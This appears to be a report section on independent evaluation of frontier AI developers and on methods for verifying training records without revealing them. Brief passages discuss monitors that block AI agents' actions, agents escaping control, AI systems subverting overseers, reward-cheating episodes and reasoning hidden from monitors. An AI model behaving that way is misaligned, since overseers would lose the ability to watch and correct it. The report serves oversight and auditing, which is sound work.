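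In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would commit sabotage. Anthropic gave METR the text both with and without redactions, so METR could judge the redactions themselves. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found them justified on balance. Readers still don't know what Anthropic removed, but they have an outsider's opinion that removing it was reasonable. In the November 2026 assessment, METR reported Anthropic's reasons without endorsing them.

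METR then moved from evaluating single models to evaluating whole companies. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess each developer periodically and combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. The evaluators would use capability tests, evidence of real-world effects, extrapolation and information requested from the companies. A company-wide assessment can cover models that are never released to the public, which an evaluation tied to a product launch would miss.

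METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without permission and outside the company's control. This first attempt ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Except where marked in the report, no company redacted anything important to METR's conclusions.

The contrast with the Anthropic assessment probably has more to do with the questions being studied than with the companies' attitudes. To judge whether an agent could escape control, an evaluator needs to know what agents can do, what access they have and who monitors them. An evaluator who asks why models are improving needs the history of compute, algorithms and data, which is close to the developer's training recipe. A four-company assessment of why models are improving would be far more useful than a study of Anthropic alone,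 because it could show whether the whole industry had sped up. But it would also give one small team access to the most valuable secrets of four rivals.

### Figures that companies could report regularly

Evaluators would not need to negotiate for every figure if developers reported a standard set. Chan and colleagues, who recommended confidentially collecting figures on how companies divide their compute, also want companies to track how far AI has automated AI research by recording the capital share of research spending, how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which AI systems subvert the people or programs overseeing them. They argue that benchmark scores measure what a model can do in a test but not how much work it has taken over or whether oversight is keeping up.

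The capital share is the part of spending that goes to things such as computing power instead of people. A rise may mean that AI is replacing human work, or only that the company bought more chips for training. Data on how researchers spend their time helps to distinguish the two. If they write less code and spend more time reviewing code written by AI agents, the agents have taken over part of the job. METR's data on staff numbers and spending on agents would have allowed a similar comparison.

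Ratios like this can reveal a total, even though they look safe to publish. Suppose a company reports that 90% of its research spending is capital, and outsiders estimate from public profiles that it has 4,000 research staff costing $500,000 each. The staff cost $2 billion, which must be the other 10%, so the company spends about $20 billion on research, including $18 billion on capital. To address this problem, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies share the most sensitive figures only with outside auditors or key government officials.

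Anthropic has already published some figures of this kind. In September 2026, it introduced an index with six levels, from 0 (work without AI) to 5 (work that AI does entirely on its own). Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains that at level 4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it. By August, Claude worked at this level on 26% of the measured work, up from less than 1% in February. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work.

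The same release included figures on oversight. About 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. A monitoring program checked each action before it took effect and blocked about one in every 47,000 decisions. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions, so the program must have blocked more than 21,000 in the month. A second program reviewed transcripts afterwards and flagged one or two in every 1,000, and people examined about 50 high-priority cases a week. Outside evaluators can follow these rates over time, but the blocked decisions could range from harmless mistakes to attempts to escape control. To judge how serious they were, evaluators would need a breakdown by type and some of the transcripts.

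Anthropic also disclosed that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research during one week in July went to safety work. For research carried out by AI, the share was about 12%. The company calls these estimates conservative and says some safety research depends more on people's expertise than on chips. One week is a small sample, and the company chose which week to report. A yearly average with a fixed definition of safety work would be harder to influence and would reveal no more about total compute.

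Anthropic wants other developers to publish similar measurements, though it acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work has its own risks. If each company defines "leading" a task differently, outsiders can compare a company only with its own past, as with pretraining losses. Even so, a published series would have given METR a starting point and let it spend its eleven weeks on the harder question of what caused the change.

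### Who controls publication

By September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had said publicly that evaluators should be free to publish. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted them to report key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". Companies had also pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

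However, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) cites two people familiar with the private negotiations who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies were worried about trade secrets, and especially that embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer for long periods with access similar to an employee's, might take what they learned to a rival. The proposed safeguards included having the developer's employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

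Both safeguards can weaken the assessment. Staff may speak less freely if a colleague is watching, which is presumably one reason METR asked for private interviews. A ban on working at two companies would make comparisons harder, because few people have the expertise and each would see only one developer's records. A waiting period between assignments might protect recent secrets while limiting comparisons less, but methods that take years to develop would still be sensitive when it ended.

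On 14 October, METR proposed its own conditions, asking for private interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that talks had recently moved in the evaluators' favour. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. METR can question the redactions in public as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

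Anthropic is developing three levels of access, with different rights to publish:

| Level | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Investigations with a narrow scope | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | Without approval; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

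The approval clause at the first level lets a developer suppress an unwelcome result altogether. If the contract also forbids mentioning the refusal, the evaluator cannot warn readers that the result exists. METR avoids this problem because it has the right to say that redactions mattered, so a company cannot hide damaging evidence without a public note that something important was removed. The note may have little effect if every report contains one, because readers could not tell a damaging redaction from a routine one.

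SecureBio is using its access to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, and Anthropic may expand SecureBio's rights afterwards. Some restriction makes sense here even without commercial reasons, because details of how a model could help someone make a weapon are dangerous. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

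Even at the third level, METR can't see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Excluding the design protects one of the developer's most valuable secrets, and evaluators can answer most, though not all, questions about risk without it. For example, an evaluator might want to see a new design to confirm that it doesn't let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, because monitors that read the written reasoning would then catch less. The developer could answer that question with a checklist instead, but the evaluator would have to take the developer's word for it.

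Evaluators also have to show they can keep secrets. METR published its approach to protecting confidential information in February 2026. In August, it disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year, summarised in its *Updates*. Attackers stole an access key for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An organisation that holds several developers' training figures would be a more attractive target than any one of those developers, so developers have some reason to limit what leaves their own computers. Evaluators can help by working on the developer's hardware at its offices.

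McCandlish described the November assessment as separate from the embedded evaluations, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from it. Anthropic has since promised much narrower redactions, so the assessment doesn't show how the new terms work. METR's first reports as an embedded evaluator should show how much narrower the redactions are in practice.

Developers still choose their evaluators, and experts told Reuters that this threatens the evaluators' independence. Anthropic's stated criteria exclude evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR meets the financial criterion more easily than a consultancy would because it is funded by donations, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. But it depends on developers for access, and a company that dislikes a report can offer the next assessment to another evaluator.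 A legal right of access, or a regulator that assigned evaluators to companies, would remove the pressure to please developers.

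## How a summary can be checked without showing the log

An auditor who receives only totals can't tell whether they are accurate or complete. METR had this problem at Anthropic, where it depended on records the company supplied. If the developer of the example run declares 20 trillion tokens and 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the two figures may be consistent with each other and still both be wrong. Researchers have proposed several ways to check such figures while keeping the log private. The easiest methods only stop a developer from changing its records later, and nobody has yet used the strongest on a frontier training run.

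### Fixing the record in advance

A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the file changes the whole string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. A developer can therefore publish the hash of its log, called a commitment, and keep the log private. If it later shows the log to an auditor, the auditor can hash the log and compare the result with the published hash. For short entries, such as a token count, the developer must also mix in a secret random number, for the same reason that code names need a keyed hash.

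With one hash for the whole log, the developer would have to show all of it or nothing. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, allows it to show single rows. For the example run, it works like this:

1. The developer hashes each of the 300,000 rows in the step-level log.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 150,000.
3. It repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains after 19 rounds.
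4. It publishes the root or gives it to the auditor.

The developer can later prove what row 120,000 contained by giving the auditor that row and the 19 neighbouring hashes on the way to the root. The auditor combines them and checks that the result matches the root. At 32 bytes each, the hashes take up about 600 bytes and reveal nothing about the other rows. The developer can also store a running sum of tokens at every node of the tree. The root then commits the developer to the declared total as well, but each opened row reveals a few subtotals.

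A commitment is stronger evidence if the developer makes it during the run. A developer that publishes a root every day would have to invent a false log while training, before it knows which rows an auditor will ask for, whereas one that waits until the run ends has months to compose one.

Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that developers sign their models, and statements about the datasets behind them, with Sigstore, a system for signing open-source software. A signature lets a user confirm who issued a record and that nobody has changed it since. Neither a signature nor a commitment shows that the record was true when it was made, because a log of invented numbers also has a valid root.

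### Repeating random parts of the run

An auditor can test whether the numbers in a summary describe real training by repeating some of it. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and commits to them, along with the data order and the settings. The auditor chooses intervals at random only after the developer has made this commitment. For each interval, a machine that both sides trust loads the first checkpoint, trains on the recorded data and compares its result with the next checkpoint.

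If the developer falsified a share f of the intervals, the chance that n random checks include at least one of them is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the intervals are falsified and the auditor checks 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one falsified interval is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. With 30 checks it is only 26%. These figures hardly depend on the length of the run, so a longer run needs a smaller share of its intervals checked. But random checks are poor at finding rare events. If the developer falsified only one interval in a run of 30,000, 300 checks would miss it 99% of the time.

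In the example run, a checkpoint every 10 steps would give 30,000 intervals. Repeating 300 of them would take 1% of the original computing and cost about $670,000. But the weights alone fill 800 gigabytes at two bytes each, so saving them at every checkpoint would take 24 petabytes. Saving the training program's running averages, which the auditor also needs to resume training, would multiply that several times. A checkpoint every 100 steps would cut the storage to a tenth but raise the cost of repeating 300 intervals to $6.7 million.

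Repeating a computation seldom gives exactly the same result. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the answer, and different chips add in different orders. The auditor therefore has to accept small differences, and a dishonest developer can try to make changes small enough to be accepted.

In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) study this problem for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. They compare gradients instead of weights at the end of each interval, because the steps that turn a gradient into a weight change can shrink the traces of cheating. To set the tolerance, they run honest training on a range of chips, record how far the gradients differ, and allow three times that difference. They tested four kinds of cheating: skipping a tenth of each batch, reusing old gradients, calculating at lower precision and altering the input.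 The check caught every case in the intervals it examined. Without the threefold margin, it wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest steps.

They also tried a subtler attack, in which the company steers the model towards wrong answers on chosen examples as strongly as the check permits. On a model with four billion parameters and 2,000 steps between checkpoints, the attack succeeded every time against an older check based on the distance between weights. It never succeeded against the gradient check.

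The whole procedure added 14.3% to the computing in a modelled run of a million steps that adjusted about 25 million weights. Lengthening the intervals from one step to 2,000 reduced the stored evidence from about 91 tebibytes to 46 gibibytes. Both figures are low partly because the committee checks very little. Its five members repeat 5% of the 500 intervals, or 25 in total, so if 1% of the intervals are falsified, they have about a 23% chance of finding one. Su and colleagues compensate by requiring a deposit that the company loses if the committee catches it falsifying intervals. A frontier developer would need to face a fine or a loss of reputation large enough to have the same effect. The committee also sees the data and the trained weights, which a frontier developer would be unlikely to accept.

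### Checking which data went in

A developer could try to construct a false history that ends in the real model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call the task of ruling this out proof of training data. Their method fixes the random choices in a run by deriving them from the data itself. The developer hashes every document, joins the hashes together with a number r of its choice, and hashes the result:

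s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₙ) ‖ r)

H is the hash function, and the double bars mean joining end to end. A public program uses s to generate the starting weights and the order of the documents. If the developer later removes a document from the declared dataset, or changes one character, the program produces a different order that no longer matches the checkpoints.

To test that fit, the auditor uses the drop in loss that membership inference relies on, which is largest just after the model trains on a document and then partly fades. For a document d and a checkpoint W, the degree of memorisation is

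M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model reads d. An auditor can look for the jump by running the model on 1% of the documents, without retraining anything. Choi and colleagues report that their new tests take 1.3% of the compute used for the original training.

The researchers tried the tests on a small, 124-million-parameter language model trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. Memorisation patterns revealed training histories spliced together from two runs, fake checkpoints made by averaging real ones, and skipped data. Undeclared data was harder to find, because auditors can't test for documents they don't know about. When the researchers secretly added 5% computer code to one segment, the weights moved unusually far, and retraining that segment confirmed the discrepancy. But a modest addition confined to a few segments would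 go undetected, so the method can't yet detect a pirated book or a hidden backdoor.

Later tests by Su and colleagues were less encouraging. Their steering attack succeeded 86% of the time against a simplified memorisation check, the same rate as with no check. The comparison is a little unfair to the original protocol, which also retrains suspicious segments.

Reinforcement learning is a more serious gap. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the protocol doesn't apply where the data is not fully known before training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes much of its own data during the run, so nobody can hash it in advance. An auditor could still repeat single steps from the model's saved attempts, but would no longer be protected against a false training history. Choi and colleagues also assume that the auditor may see the data, code and weights. To limit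 that access, they suggest giving the auditor only hashes and running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust.

### Evidence from the chips

All these checks start from a history that the developer wrote. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes collecting evidence from the chips as well. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would pause the chip's work, hash the part of the model in its memory and store the hash where the developer can't alter it. An inspector could later take a random chip, read the hash and ask the developer for a training history that leads to those weights. They would check the history on a trusted, isolated cluster, so the inspector would never see the raw data or the model.

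An auditor can find a large run by inspecting only a few chips. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips and secretly trains on 20,000 of them for 30 days, and each chip stores a hash every ten days on average. About 95% of the training chips, or 19% of all the developer's chips, will hold at least one hash. The chance of missing all of these chips in n inspections is 0.81ⁿ, so 11 inspections give a 90% chance of finding the run.

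Smaller runs take far more work to detect. Shavit estimates that finding a run of about 10²⁵ operations among ten million chips would take 232,000 inspections a year. That would occupy about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

Nobody has built this system. The chip's software would need to locate the model in its memory and distinguish training from other heavy work such as climate modelling. Chips already sold may lack the necessary security features. Shavit also leaves open how to prove that a training history is genuine, a problem that the later work on training data only partly solves.

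### A program that reads the log and releases the answer

An enclave is an isolated part of a computer that hides its contents even from the computer's owner. It can also prove which program it is running, a process called attestation. The chip hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. An auditor checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and confirms that the hash matches the program both sides agreed on.

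For the example run, the developer would send its log into the enclave, where the agreed program would first check it against the committed root. The program could then release:

- the number of tokens to one significant figure
- a yes or no for each legal compute threshold
- the loss at a few widely spaced points
- the share of reinforcement learning episodes that earned a reward by cheating, with the sample size and, if single records need protection, the noise that differential privacy requires
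- the number of missing or repeated steps.

The auditor would learn only the figures and could be confident that they follow from the committed log. The program in the enclave can't check whether the log describes the real run. If the developer left out a month of training before committing the log, the program would still add up the entries correctly, but the totals would omit that month.

Running the training inside an enclave would remove that weakness, but large models don't fit. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Trusting What You Cannot See* that even a small image model took about 31 times as long to train this way. Their system, AFTUNE, trains at full speed on ordinary chips and uses an enclave only to repeat samples of the work. It divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps. The company doing the training hashes the values that pass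 between blocks, and the customer, who never sees the weights, later picks blocks for the enclave to recalculate.

Hashing and storage slowed fine-tuning by 11–36% for two language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Recalculating one block took between 21 seconds and two minutes. The stored evidence took up 131 to 304 gigabytes for 2,048 training examples. At the lower rate, a run on a billion examples would need 64 petabytes, so the method suits fine-tuning much better than pretraining.

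How many blocks the customer must check depends on the suspected offence:

| Offence | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping half the steps | 5% of all blocks | 99.3% |
| Poisoning 10% of the data | 20% of all blocks | 35.9% |
| Poisoning 10% of the data | 10% of input blocks only | 97.8% |
| Altering 10% of the weights in one step | 50% of all blocks | 50.0% |

Jin and colleagues calculated these figures for the smaller model, with blocks of four layers and eight steps. The figures show how much an auditor gains from knowing where to look, and why the company must not learn the auditor's plan before committing.

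OpenMined has used a simpler arrangement. Outside researchers write a program, the data's owner reviews and runs it, and the researchers receive only the approved result. Researchers working with the Christchurch Call, an international initiative against terrorist content online, studied social media recommendation algorithms this way. OpenMined also worked with the UK's AI Safety Institute on tests in which the evaluator and the model's owner keep their secrets from each other. These projects involved finished systems, so they are only indirect evidence that the approach would suit training logs.

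An auditor who relies on an enclave must trust the chip's maker and the chip's resistance to attack, because anyone who extracts the built-in key can forge attestations. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that existing AI chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. A company facing a domestic auditor is a weaker threat than a state, since it would risk prosecution by tampering with its hardware.

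The answers can reveal proprietary information too. A long series of programs that each look harmless could narrow down the compute figure, just as threshold questions can. Verified answers are also more useful to a rival than declared ones, because the rival can trust them. The developer and the auditor should therefore agree in advance on all the outputs and how often the program may run.

### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

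With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can show a reader that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The proof relies on mathematics, so the reader needn't trust the developer's machines. To make one, the developer rewrites a calculation as a long list of equations that hold only if every step was correct, then produces a short proof that it knows hidden values satisfying all of them.

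Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, apply this to training with a protocol called ZkAudit:

1. The developer commits to every item in its dataset.
2. A public source of randomness sets the order of the data.
3. For each batch, the developer proves that it calculated the gradient and changed the weights correctly.
4. It publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
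5. An auditor sends a question in the form of a program, such as whether any training image closely resembles a given photograph.
6. The developer runs the program on the committed data and weights, and publishes the answer with a proof.

The models, an image classifier with a few million weights and a system for recommending films, were tiny by current standards. Proving one training step on a single image took between 48 seconds and five and a half minutes, depending on the numerical precision. Checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second. Rounding the numbers to suit the equations lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points on three image datasets.

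A copyright check on 1,020 flower images cost $108. Testing whether the film system suppressed a particular title cost between $0.42 and about $11, depending on the precision. The most expensive audit cost $8,456 because it required proving the film system's training twice to see how a change would have affected its recommendations.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol reveals the model's design and doesn't protect against poisoned data. A proof shows that the developer trained on the committed items, but not where those items came from or what else the company trained. The researchers also point out that an auditor could ask for all the training data, so the developer must be able to refuse.

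Cryptographic proofs can hide training data more easily than the training procedure. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that they usually expose the procedure, because the public program that checks the proof contains it. For a frontier developer, the procedure may be a more valuable secret than most of the data.

Proofs have since become partly feasible for language models. VeriLoRA, a system for fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to a model, can prove one step for a 13-billion-parameter model in about 250 seconds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes how developers could combine proofs of single steps into one certificate for a whole run. It also describes proofs that a developer added the noise that differential privacy requires at each step.

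Another approach proves the outcome of training rather than each step. With *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a developer would prove that a hidden, committed checkpoint reaches a stated score on data the auditor chose. The computation needed for the proof doesn't grow with the length of the run. This would suit a published pretraining loss like OpenAI's, since outsiders could confirm the number on their own text without seeing the model. It wouldn't show how much computing the run used or what data went into it. The prototype so far measures only the main operations of a language model.

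### A proposal for frontier runs

Proving every operation of a frontier run is infeasible with existing methods. By one estimate, the proof would require about 500,000 times as much extra computation as the training itself, which would cost over $33 trillion for the example run.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposed a design that avoids most of this work. The developer commits to its data, its starting weights and a private description of the training procedure. During the run, its chips hash selected intermediate values at every step, and a separate device, ideally one the auditor owns, hashes the traffic between servers. The auditor later picks steps and values at random, and the developer proves that those values follow from the committed procedure and match the traffic.

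Checking a random sample of entries makes the proofs practical. If at least 1% of the entries in a calculation are wrong, checking 4,605 random entries has at most about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing every error. Commitments alone don't stop a developer from inventing a log, but the network device makes this harder because the developer would also have to produce matching traffic between thousands of chips. The proof also covers the rounded arithmetic that the chips perform, so the auditor doesn't have to allow for rounding differences that could conceal cheating.

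The design includes a running count of compute. The developer publishes a maximum before the run, and each proof adds the operations of one step to the total and shows that the total is still below the maximum. A regulator could confirm that a run stayed under 10²⁶ operations without learning the model's exact design, though the regulator could infer the model's number of layers and approximate size.

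Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a proof of concept would take about 36 months, until mid-2029. They expect it to add roughly 2–10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3, mostly because the chips must add numbers in a fixed order so that a repeated step gives an identical result. No such system exists yet, and the slowdown could be much larger for long documents, where fixing the order currently makes one part of the calculation 23–82% slower.

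They list 13 unsolved problems. They consider the riskiest to be proving the backward pass for a model with at least a million parameters, and say nobody has done this. They presumably mean in the chips' own arithmetic, because ZkAudit did it for a small classifier with simplified numbers. If such a proof is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

The plan also covers only the simplest kind of large run. It leaves out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning, training across several data centres and the traffic inside a server. Many of the strongest models use at least one of these, so a working prototype in 2029 might apply to few frontier runs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that each could be added later as an extension, and that pretraining is the right place to start because every later stage builds on it.

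### Computing that nobody logged

A developer could prove every figure about one run while hiding another. Baker and colleagues therefore separate checking that declared uses of computing are as described from checking that there are no undeclared uses. To find undeclared uses, an auditor can compare the logged work with the total capacity of the developer's chips.

Suppose the developer of the example run has 20,000 chips available for 90 days:

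| Item | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Total capacity (20,000 × 90 × 24) | 43.2 |
| Downtime of 5% | −2.2 |
| Example run | −33.3 |
| Unexplained | 7.7 |

At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, the unexplained 7.7 million chip-hours could supply about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the 10²⁵ level at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. An auditor who knew everything about the declared run could still miss a second model subject to the EU's strictest duties.

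To close the gap, the developer also has to account for its experiments, customer queries and failed runs. If it documented another six million chip-hours, the remaining 1.7 million would allow only about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and Thiergart describe the aim as showing that too few chip-hours are left for a violation. The auditor would also need to spot-check the smaller jobs, because a developer could disguise part of a hidden run as thousands of experiments.

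The developer can also hide computing inside the declared run by understating the run's efficiency. The example run takes 33.3 million chip-hours at 40% of peak speed but only 26.7 million at 50%. A developer that achieved 50% and declared 40% would free 6.7 million chip-hours, enough for another 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations at the higher speed. The declared token count and total compute would still be accurate. An auditor could help expose this by repeating a few intervals on the same kind of chips and timing them, provided the auditor uses the developer's real software and a similar arrangement of machines.

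Limiting the connections between chips could make some of the accounting unnecessary. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside. The developer could use these chips to answer customers' queries but could not use them efficiently in a large training run, so an auditor could leave them out of the calculation without knowing what they were used for. However, the developer would no longer be able to switch these chips between serving customers and its own large research runs.

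These checks don't reveal chips the auditor doesn't know about. A developer might rent them from a cloud company abroad or train through a subsidiary. Shavit proposes a register that tracks each chip from the factory to its owner, which is practical because few factories can make the most advanced chips. Within one country, an auditor could start with purchase records and cloud contracts.

Employees are another source of evidence. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews the measures closest to ready, since they need no new technology. How well these measures work depends on how many people know about a hidden run and how loyal those people are to the company.
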